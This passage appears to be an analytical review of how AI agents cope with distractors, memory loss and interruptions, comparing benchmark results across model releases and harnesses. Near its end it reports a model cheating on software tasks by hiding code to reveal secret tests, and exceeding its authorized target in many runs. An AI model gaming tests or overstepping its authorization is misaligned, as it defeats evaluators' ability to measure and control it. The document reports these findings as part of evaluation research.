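Ordinary variation between runs makes recovery hard to measure precisely. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduces faults into an agent's tools and counts the agent as recovered if it reaches the same final state as a run without the fault. But two fault-free runs of the same task reached the same state only 63.3% of the time. A recovery rate of about 60% could therefore mean the faults did almost no harm.

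Agents do worse when nothing signals an error. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) reports that on the benchmark's hardest tasks, agents increasingly fail by solving the wrong problem. They misread the task, devise a test based on the same misreading, pass it and declare the work finished. Telling such an agent to check its work may not help, because the check repeats the mistake. Distraction can cause the same kind of failure. If an agent starts comparing hotels instead of booking a train, every click may work, so no error message will show it that it has left its task.

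## What reduces distraction, and is the gain in the model or in the harness?

Training and context management have both reduced distraction, while prompt instructions have helped less reliably. The largest recorded gains came from changing the harness, mostly by restoring memory that a simpler harness discarded, so they don't measure how much less distracted the model became.

### Asking the model to ignore irrelevant text

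The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. When Shi and colleagues told models in 2023 that they could ignore irrelevant information in the problem, accuracy on GSM-IC rose. Every GSM-IC problem contains an irrelevant sentence, so the advice always applied.

Lee and colleagues found that prompting helped much less on NoisyBench. They tested it on three models with three kinds of distractor, and scores rose in five of the nine combinations and fell in four. The two Qwen3 models' scores changed little, from a 6.2% fall to a 2.0% rise. The small DeepSeek model's score fell 27% with random chats but rose 128% with hard negatives, or 24% when scores are averaged with the arithmetic mean.

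The two studies used different prompts, so the results from Lee and colleagues don't prove that the 2023 instruction has stopped working. Lee and colleagues used Corpus-in-Context prompting, which helps a model find and combine information in a large collection of documents. But an instruction to ignore irrelevant text doesn't identify which text is irrelevant, which is hard to determine when a distractor closely resembles the evidence. Asking agents to ignore pop-ups also failed in the 2024 tests by Zhang, Yu and Yang.

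### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

Lee and colleagues also built a training set, NoisyInstruct, from questions, answers, distractors and hints that contain useful information. Some examples have only a question and answer, while others add a hint, a distractor or both. The researchers used this set in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learns to imitate the answers in the examples.
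- **Outcome reward:** the model writes several answers to each question, a second model judges them, and training makes the better answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO.
- **Outcome reward plus RARE:** the model also earns a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. RARE stands for Rationale-Aware Reward.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that guesses correctly earns as much as one that found the relevant evidence. RARE adds a reward for finding that evidence.

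The table shows scores with hard negatives, using the harmonic mean of the eleven tests.

| Model | Untreated | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward plus RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

RARE added about two points to each model's score. In the two smaller models, the outcome reward alone produced most of the gain, so Lee and colleagues understate its value when they list it among the methods that fail. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the outcome reward added only 0.7 points, and RARE accounted for most of a small improvement.

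Some of the published percentages exaggerate the benefit. The small DeepSeek model's reported gain of 306% falls to 58% when calculated with the ordinary mean. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports a score of 55.5 after RARE, a gain of 55%. But the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6, a gain of 25%.

A model's scores with distractors could also rise because it became better at the tasks in general. The share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell steadily during training with RARE, which is more direct evidence of reduced distraction. RARE requires a known piece of useful information for every training example, which is easy to supply in synthetic examples but often unavailable in records of real work.

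Supervised fine-tuning lowered both Qwen3 models' scores by about a third. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities a model already had. Reinforcement learning probably disturbs those abilities less, because it strengthens the better answers among those the model produces itself instead of training it to imitate somebody else's. After fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model did better with hard negatives but worse with random documents and random chats.

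### Training against stray instructions

Reinforcement learning also helped a model ignore notes that look like instructions. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new items made the same way as DistractionIF. The reward was the share of the five grading criteria that an answer met, so an answer that ignored two of the three notes got a higher reward than one that followed all three. The table shows pass rates before and after training.

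| Where the user's task appears | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the document | 54.0% | 66.0% | 12.0 points |
| In a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% | 2.9 points |
| In the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% | 15.5 points |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 15.5%" is the last figure, in percentage points, and the average gain was about 10 points. All the training items put the task and document in the same message, but the model also applied what it learned to the other two arrangements. It did slightly better on two general tests of instruction following, which suggests it hadn't simply learned to ignore instructions.

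The same generator produced the training and test documents from the same kinds of notes. The model may have learned to recognise those kinds of notes, and the gain could be smaller on real office documents.

The results also weaken Su and colleagues' perplexity-based explanation for why larger models follow notes more often, because a model can evidently become much better at ignoring notes with little change in its ratio of distracted to correct perplexity. Training raised Qwen3-8B's ratio only from 1.45 to 1.51, far below Qwen3-0.6B's 2.24, yet the trained Qwen3-8B had a higher average pass rate than Qwen3-0.6B (69% versus 66%).

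### Compaction and what it loses

Training changes how a model handles a distractor. Masking intrusion heads does too, but it has worked only in small models. Context management instead tries to keep the distractor out of the context, or to remove it once it is no longer needed.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes three forms of compaction. The simplest drops text by a fixed rule, such as clearing old tool results. Another has a model summarize the history, which is the default in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the newest form, developers train the model to do the compaction. Dropping old tool results has worked about as well as summarizing in some tests, although a fixed rule drops them whether or not they will matter later.

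All three lose information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Suppose a coding agent finds that restarting a server doesn't fix a fault because an old configuration file reloads each time. If the summary records only that restarting failed, the agent may have to track down the file again. Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary draws on the one before. Mittal also found that agents declined faster with a shortened history, which is another reason for caution.

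The model that edits the context can also be distracted by it. Lee and colleagues tested one method that refines the prompt, one that keeps an external memory and one that organises the context into a playbook. None made models noticeably more robust on NoisyBench. They removed only some of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

### Notes and searchable history

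An agent can avoid relying on a single summary by storing information outside its context window. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over from one window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from its notes, such as a requirement or a test result. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default within weeks, but didn't report how much it improves results.

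*PRO-LONG* (2026) tests searchable history on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. The harness logs the game, and the agent searches the log with code. One agent wrote a script that replayed every past action to check whether its theory of the game predicted the boards it had seen. On the public games, PRO-LONG came within two to four points of the strongest earlier harnesses for a sixth to a quarter of the cost.

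Games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark fill a context quickly. Each board is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so at one token per cell, a window of 175,000 tokens holds at most 42 boards. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls context management a central challenge. A team at Duke University let a model retrieve parts of its history with Python code, and the model solved all three games that were public at the time in about as many actions as people needed.

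A searchable history keeps old material out of the context without deleting it. The agent still has to realise that it needs something and search for the right thing, and it has no reason to search for a constraint it has forgotten.

Notes can also create distractors. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) describes turning off the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude because they mixed up work with a project for a child. Breunig's favourite example of a persistent error is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spent many hours of a Pokémon game looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. The guard wants tea in the 2004 remake, but Gemini was playing the 1996 original, where he wants lemonade. If an agent writes such a mistake into its notes, it will remain after every compaction.

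### Handing subtasks to a fresh context

An agent can also complete a subtask in a separate context and keep only a short summary of it, as in *Context-Folding* (2025). A booking agent could compare 40 trains this way and return to its main task with only one departure time.

Sandlund trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to divide up long documents. The harness has only two tools. One reads a chosen stretch of the document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model on a subtask. Each copy has a context of 8,000 tokens.

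One training question asks how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper noun than without. The first copy of the model splits the document in half, gives each half to another copy, and tells it to count both kinds of sentence in each section. Those copies keep splitting their halves until the pieces are short enough to read. The copies then pass their counts back up to be added together. For tasks where order matters, each copy reads one piece, updates a running result and hands the rest to the next copy.

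Sandlund compared this system with GPT-5.4, which read the whole document in a context window of up to a million tokens. The untrained Qwen model also read the whole document, but with a window limited to 64,000 tokens. The table shows percentage scores on OOLONG-synth, which joins many short items into a long document and asks for totals and comparisons.

| Document length (tokens) | GPT-5.4 | Trained small model, 8,000-token contexts | Untrained small model |
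|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 53.6 |
| 40,000 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 38.8 |
| 80,000 | 53.9 | 56.1 | – |
| 160,000 | 55.6 | 46.4 | – |
| 320,000 | 47.9 | 47.0 | – |

On documents longer than 40,000 tokens, the small model was roughly level with GPT-5.4. It was slightly ahead at one length, slightly behind at another and nine points behind at the third, so Sandlund's conclusion that it matches GPT-5.4 is too strong. Each score comes from only 30 questions, so any of these gaps could be chance. GPT-5.4 was no longer a frontier model when the paper appeared in October 2026.

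On RULER, the small model did worse than GPT-5.4 at every length above 20,000 tokens, and at 320,000 it scored 85.8% to GPT-5.4's 95.4%. Delegation protected the model from surrounding filler but introduced errors when the answer depended on combining many partial results. The model found every hidden sentence in all eight needle-in-a-haystack tasks, even in the longest documents. But its score for identifying a document's most common words fell from 100% to 18%, because the copies passed on incomplete counts.

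The harness helped little without the training. GPT-5.4 and two open models rarely delegated sensibly, and sometimes passed the original question on unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more intelligently but started so many copies that it used $300 of credit on a 100-question test. The gain therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The result also shows that supervised fine-tuning can work when it teaches a model how to use a tool, even though it made models worse on NoisyBench.

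### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest evidence of how much a harness can change a score. Its scores depend on how many actions an agent uses compared with people, so an agent loses points if it has to relearn a game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's setup kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of deleting old messages.

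| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are the model's best scores at any reasoning effort. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it was at least 96.7% at every effort level, including "none". More reasoning seems to have partly made up for lost memory in the standard setup, but it made little difference when the harness preserved the model's earlier work.

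These gaps don't measure distraction alone. If the harness deletes the message where the agent learned that a blue switch opens a door, the agent may spend ten moves testing the switch again because it lost information it needed, rather than because irrelevant context distracted it. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to this kind of memory loss. It also says that a fuller context can slightly impair performance, which is closer to distraction, but doesn't measure that effect separately.

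The published comparison changes what the model remembers, how full its context is and how the harness stores its history at the same time. To measure how much of the difference is due to distraction, an experiment would have to give the model the same useful memory in both setups and add irrelevant records to only one.

Other harnesses show similar jumps but are harder to compare. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with a searchable log and the ability to write code, compared with 30.16% in the standard setup. Strands Agents makes the harness, and the two scores appear to come from different sets of games. The ability to run code also does much more than reduce distraction, since it lets an agent simulate a game and search for a solution.

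### Should the model or the whole system be judged?

The case for judging the whole system is that people only ever use a model inside a harness. A traveller wants to know whether the agent will book the right train, and doesn't care whether the model ignored a pop-up or the harness removed it. No harness is neutral, either. OpenAI points out that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so a setup without them tests a model under conditions it wasn't trained for. By this argument, GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% predicts its performance in OpenAI's products better than its 70.3% does.

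The case for judging the model is that a harness may protect it only from the distractors its designers expected. If the booking agent's harness deletes pop-ups, the agent will get a perfect score on a test with pop-ups but may still follow a stray line in a confirmation email. A harness built for one kind of task may also not help with another. ARC Prize makes a related argument for its standard setup, in which a model has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way.

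Testing models in the same setup also prevents misleading comparisons. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. The setup can also change which model looks best. Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard setup with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 first with 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming the setup for either score.

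François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, does not accept harnesses built for the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every user, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

Publishing both scores is the right policy for distraction too, because they serve different purposes. Someone choosing an agent should look at the whole system's score, tested with the kinds of distractor it will encounter. Showing that models themselves have become harder to distract requires comparing them in the same harness. Even that comparison can favour one model, since a harness that suits the way one developer trains its models may put another's at a disadvantage. Testing each model in several harnesses would show whether an improvement depends on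 a particular pairing of model and harness.

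## Has robustness improved from one generation to the next, or levelled off?

During 2026, frontier models became much better at finding information in long contexts, and the best now score so high on the standard test that the test can show little further progress. Agents have improved quickly at office tasks that include planted distractions, though improvements in general ability may explain much of that gain. For stray instructions, pop-ups and recovery, the main studies don't compare enough successive releases to show a trend.

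### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, successive releases need to take the same test, in the same setup and with the same reasoning effort. They should also belong to the same model class (both Opus models, for example), and the test has to be hard enough that the newer model can still lose points. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

Scores can rise between model generations partly because the test changed. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, and Fable 5.2 earned 89.3% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 83.5% on those same offline tasks, so the new model accounts for only 5.8 points of the 11.4-point difference.

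The same model can also get different scores from different testers. Anthropic's system card (safety and performance report) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two scores for GPT-5.2 on one long-context test, 70.0% reported by OpenAI and 63.9% measured by the outside evaluator Context Arena. Changing the harness can make an even larger difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

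### Eight similar answers in a million tokens

In the hardest version of MRCR, called eight-needle, the conversation contains the right answer and seven hard negatives. The score is the average similarity between the model's answer and the right one.

OpenAI's unbroken series of results at the longest context length starts in March 2026. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted only 256,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 restored the million-token window that GPT-4.1 had offered. The table combines figures from OpenAI and Anthropic with figures from two secondary sources, the website CodingFleet and the blogger thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*.

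| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 36.6% | thezvi; CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% | thezvi; CodingFleet |

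OpenAI's progress came in two jumps with a pause between them. Retrieval stayed at about 74% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to more than 96% with GPT-6 Astra, so comparing only the first two models would have suggested that progress had levelled off. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, OpenAI reports a rise from 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

Other developers' models also score close to the maximum. AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026), a ranking from October, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.1%. The software developer Simon Willison suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting challenges of long contexts. The scores support this for retrieval among similar passages, but MRCR doesn't test whether the same model would ignore a stray instruction or return to a task after a pop-up.

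Models have clearly improved since 2025, although the tests have changed. In June 2025, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model* described a test of how well models understand long stories. OpenAI's o3 answered perfectly up to 8,000 tokens, but its score fell sharply at 192,000, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%. GPT-6 Astra's perfect MRCR score came from contexts at least a third longer than 192,000 tokens.

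### Why Claude's score fell

Claude's scores don't show a steady trend. They rose from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but those models belong to different classes, so the rise may partly reflect size as well as newer training. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are successive models in the same class, the score at the greatest length fell by more than half.

thezvi attributes the fall to thinking. Opus 4.6 could use a very large thinking budget, and Opus 4.7 doesn't support that setting. Anthropic did allow Opus 4.6 up to 64,000 tokens of thinking for the scores in the table. But Opus 4.6 did about as well at maximum effort when it chose for itself how much to think, scoring 93.0% at the shorter length and 76.0% at the longer one. The fixed budget was therefore not essential. Opus 4.7 may simply have thought less on these questions, or its training may have put less weight on this kind of retrieval.

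Opus 4.7's scores on GraphWalks rose, so it hadn't become worse at long contexts in general. A customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement also said its long-context performance was the most consistent of any model they had tried, though a testimonial chosen for an announcement is weak evidence. Most likely, Opus 4.7 lost a particular skill or no longer tends to think long enough to use it.

This reversal also makes OpenAI's series harder to interpret. OpenAI publishes the best score at any effort level, so a newer model might score higher partly because it thinks longer. That would still benefit users who can run it at higher effort, but it wouldn't mean the model had become harder to distract at a given effort level.

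### GraphWalks at two lengths

Besides outward searches, GraphWalks includes parent questions, in which the model must name every point that links directly to a given one. Its F1 score falls when it misses correct points or adds wrong ones.

Anthropic made two small changes to the test. A model now gets full credit for correctly answering that no points qualify, and search questions now clearly ask for points at exactly the stated distance. Anthropic kept these changes for later models, so Claude's scores are comparable with one another.

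Half the problems in the long version have about 256,000 tokens and half have about a million, so comparing the two halves can show how much each model's score drops as the context gets longer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 appears to give a separate score for each half. The card for Opus 4.6 gives one score for the shorter half and one for both halves together, so the million-token figures below for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are twice the combined score minus the score for the shorter half. For Opus 4.6's search score, for example, 2 × 41.2 − 61.5 = 20.9.

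| Model | Search, 256,000 | Search, 1 million | Relative drop | Parents, 256,000 | Parents, 1 million | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 6.3 | 86% | 81.0 | 19.4 | 76% |
| Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 20.9 | 66% | 95.1 | 47.1 | 50% |
| Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 21% | 99.3 | 83.3 | 16% |
| Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 13% | 99.9 | 95.5 | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 13% | 99.96 | 97.5 | 2% |

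The drop on search questions shrank from 66% for Opus 4.6 to 21% for Opus 4.8. If the later card's million-token figures also cover both halves, Opus 4.8 would score about 50 on the longest search problems, still more than twice Opus 4.6's score. Opus 4.7 scored 58.6 on search questions between 256,000 and a million tokens, and Opus 4.6 scored 41.2 on what appears to be the same set.

Mythos 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on search questions at both lengths, but its score fell by the same proportion from the shorter length to the longer one. By that measure, robustness to extra length had stopped improving between those two models. Some of the drop comes from the larger graph rather than from irrelevant links. On parent questions, scores at the shorter length are too close to 100 to show much more improvement.

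GPT-5.5's search score fell further, from 73.7 to 45.4, a relative drop of 38%. OpenAI ran that test itself, so differences in scoring may explain some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models.

Anthropic's next two system cards use another long-context test, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the rebuilt programs passed 86.3% of hidden tests for Fable 5, 85.4% for Opus 5 and 87.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers this task close to how people use long contexts. It is less informative about distraction, because a model can score higher by programming better and the test doesn't control how much of the context is irrelevant.

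### Two games of Pokémon

Long games test whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal for many hours with a context full of old moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's long search for tea in Pokémon is an example of failure. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or game-state information.

The two games make a poor comparison because Gemini's plan would have been right in FireRed, the remake, and because the developers, the harnesses and how the models viewed the game also differed.

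Earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even when their harnesses gave them extra tools. Fable 5 finished the game with less help, so the harness can't explain the improvement. Better vision probably explains part of it, because an agent that mistakes a wall for a door will wander even if nothing distracts it. Fable 5 could also have made many detours, since finishing the game shows only that it recovered from them in time.

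Anthropic also tested how well models use their own notes in the card game Slay the Spire. Access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 therefore seems better at writing useful notes or at ignoring bad ones. It also belongs to a more capable class than Opus 4.8, so the difference isn't purely generational.

### Computer work with and without distractions

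OSWorld 2.0 measures computer use without added disturbances. Its 108 tasks run on a live Linux desktop, and an agent may take up to 500 actions with mouse and keyboard. Graders award partial credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches.

AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, gives an agent one instruction in a simulated company with 47 apps. The agent has to find the right functions, make dozens of calls that depend on one another, follow company policies and avoid planted distractions. It passes only if every final check succeeds. Each row of the table compares two models on the same version of each test.

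| Earlier and later model | OSWorld, partial credit | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | 72.9% → 77.9% (version 2.0) | 17.1% → 31.4% |
| Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 | 83.5% → 89.3% (version 2.1, offline) | 31.4% → 51.4% |
| Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | – | 26.9% → 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 65.7% → 72.6% (version 2.0, offline) | 18.1% → 41.4% |

Every later model did better. The comparisons on AutomationBench are unusually fair because Zapier uses a private set of tasks. Anthropic notes that Zapier itself tested Opus 5.5, and that the scores for Opus 5 and both OpenAI models come from Zapier's leaderboard. Fable 5.1's gain may be overstated, though. Fable 5 scored zero on any task where its safeguards were triggered, so some of the improvement may come from changes to how the test handled those cases.

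The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the gains. If a task had 20 equally hard, independent checks, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate would correspond to 91.8% success on each check and GPT-6 Astra's to 95.7%, so the error rate per check would still fall by nearly half.

AutomationBench has no matching version without distractions, so a rising score doesn't prove that models resist them better. Suppose that without the distractions, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 20% instead of 18.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 46% instead of 41.4%. The distractions would then lower each model's score by about a tenth, and all the improvement would come from greater ability at the work itself. But if Astra would score only 42% without them, it would be much more robust than Sol.

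### Is reliability keeping up with accuracy?

An agent that becomes more accurate on average may still be unpredictable on any one task. This matters because distraction often makes agents inconsistent.

Evidence from late 2025 suggested that reliability was lagging behind capability. METR, a research organization, estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which an AI agent's success rate falls to a given level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate at a task length of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record. For an 80% success rate, the task length was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

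The gap is larger than a constant risk of failure would produce. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute, the ratio of the two limits would be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

Opus 4.5's 80% limit would then be about 93 minutes. Its actual limit was much shorter, which means the agent failed fairly often on short tasks while succeeding on some very long ones. METR's estimates were rough at these lengths because there were only 14 samples, according to The Decoder.

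Tests from 2026 don't show the same lag. Toolathlon gives agents 108 tasks in apps already filled with realistic data, most of which is presumably irrelevant to any one task. Anthropic ran each task three times, and converting its percentages into numbers of tasks shows how often the models were inconsistent.

| Model | Average success | Solved all three times | Solved once or twice | Never solved |
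|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 77 | 18 | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 80.6% | 79 | 15 | 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 79 | 14 | 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 79 | 9 | 20 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, average success barely changed, while the number of tasks solved on some attempts but not others fell from 18 to 15. A difference of three tasks is too small to establish an improvement, but reliability at least didn't get worse. Fable 5.1 was the most consistent, partly because it failed more tasks on all three attempts. It solved no more tasks on all three attempts than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and the others with theirs off, which may explain some of the extra failures.

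OSWorld 2.0 shows a similar pattern. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, partial credit rose by 5.0 points, and the share of tasks completed without missing a checkpoint rose by 5.6 points, from 36.1% to 41.7%. Agents still missed at least one checkpoint in more than half the tasks. But complete success improved at least as fast as partial success, so the lag that METR measured in 2025 doesn't seem to be general.

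### Irrelevant text and long conversations

Resistance to irrelevant text has probably improved, but less clearly than retrieval has. GPT-5.5 was steadier than GPT-5.4 when pseudo-words were added, but GPT-5.4 had been no steadier than GPT-4.1. On academic questions, a little more thinking gave GPT-5.4 most of the same gain. NoisyBench, which uses more damaging hard negatives, covers only models from 2025.

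Models have improved modestly at staying on course in conversation. When Laban and colleagues repeated their test on newer models, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. GPT-6 Astra may have improved further, though OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that Astra can answer a side question without dropping the broader task. For example, a user might ask an agent to plan a trip under $500 and later ask whether the hotel has parking. An earlier model could answer the question and then stop applying the price limit.

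### Stray instructions

It is unclear whether newer models resist stray instructions better, because the trend Su and colleagues found on DistractionIF is across models of different sizes within one generation. Their training results suggest that a later generation could do better at any size.

Tests of resistance to attacks give indirect evidence of improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. A model that is better at telling a document's contents from its user's instructions should resist both attacks and leftover notes such as "Output as JSON". But a model can also learn to reject instructions because they look harmful, and that might not help it ignore a note that looks harmless.

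### Pop-ups and other interface events

The main interface studies can't confirm the expectation that agents will cope better with interruptions as they get better at using computers. RealGUINoise and D-GARA didn't compare successive releases. In AgentHijack, pop-ups reduced the newer UI-TARS model's performance more than its much larger predecessor's, while stray clicks reduced it less, so there is no clear trend.

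Faster agents may handle interruptions better, which a test without distractions wouldn't show. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the newer agent also takes fewer steps, it would have more steps left after closing a pop-up, and could complete more interrupted tasks under a fixed step limit even if it were just as easy to distract.

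OpenAI also reports that the rate of unwanted outcomes during computer use fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal safety test. In the same harness, Claude's rate fell from 18.3% for Fable 5 to 9.5% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI chose the tasks because they tended to produce misbehaviour, so the rates don't reflect ordinary use. If it chose them by looking at failures of its older models, the comparison would also favour its newer model.

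### Recovery

The higher balances of later agents in Vending-Bench don't show whether those agents recover better or derail less. Recovery-Bench and Snorkel AI's study of coding errors measure recovery more directly, but they mainly compare models from different developers.

ProgramBench allows a limited comparison between releases. In one version, a model makes five attempts to rebuild a program, and each later attempt starts with a fresh context and the code from the previous one. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives the share of hidden tests passed after the first and fifth attempts. The final column below shows the gain as a fraction of the share of tests that failed after the first attempt.

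| Model | After first attempt | After fifth attempt | Share of initial failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% | 56% |
| Opus 5 | 83% | 93% | 59% |

Opus 5 removed slightly more of its initial failures than Opus 4.8, but rounding could account for much of the difference. In an earlier measurement, a not-quite-final version of Opus 4.8 went from 79% to 88%, which would mean it removed only 43% of its initial failures. Many of the initial failures were probably unfinished work rather than wrong turns. The model also works in a fresh context, without the record of its earlier mistakes. These figures show that newer models can improve code they inherit, but give little reason to think that recovery from distraction has either improved or levelled off.

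### Do developers train towards the tests?

High scores might mean only that developers have trained their models on similar problems. OpenAI publishes MRCR's problems and scoring method, so any developer can produce more problems of the same kind. Progress on one long-context test also doesn't always carry over to another, as Opus 4.7's scores and Xu and colleagues' training results show.

Training on a skill can still make a model better at it. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to include only the context that matters in documents and slides. If that training works on a customer's files, the customer benefits whether or not OpenAI had a benchmark in mind. Training with a benchmark in mind is a problem only if the improvement disappears on unfamiliar material.

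Scores on AutomationBench's private tasks rose sharply even though developers can't train on them, which is some evidence that the improvement carries over to unseen tasks. However, developers could train on simulated companies with similar apps and traps, so the gains may still partly reflect preparation for this kind of test.

In Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark, an agent has to sift through emails, templates and case files to produce a legal document. The benchmark has both public and private tasks. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 met every requirement in 19.1% of the public tasks and 16.7% of the 120 private ones. It met 90.8% of individual requirements on the public tasks and 93.3% on the private ones. Different harnesses and effort levels were used for the two sets, but there is no sign that Fable 5.1 had memorized the public tasks.

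## What does the trend say about whether agents' incoherence will last?

Agents now finish much longer tasks than they could a year ago, so they must be staying on course for longer or recovering more often. We can't tell from this trend whether their incoherence will disappear or just occur on harder tasks.

Incoherence here means behaviour that doesn't consistently serve any one goal. Suppose a user asks an agent for the same Friday train ten times. The agent is incoherent if it books the right train six times, joins the hotel scheme twice and stops halfway twice. If it instead buys the cheapest ticket every time, even when that ticket is for Saturday, it is coherently pursuing the wrong goal.

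In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. This took sustained effort towards a goal the user hadn't set, so it wasn't distraction. In a related test, OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is evidence that Astra respects limits better, but not that it is harder to distract.

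Distraction doesn't always cause incoherence. If a pop-up leads an agent to the same wrong page in every run, the agent's errors are consistent.

### The case that the gap will close

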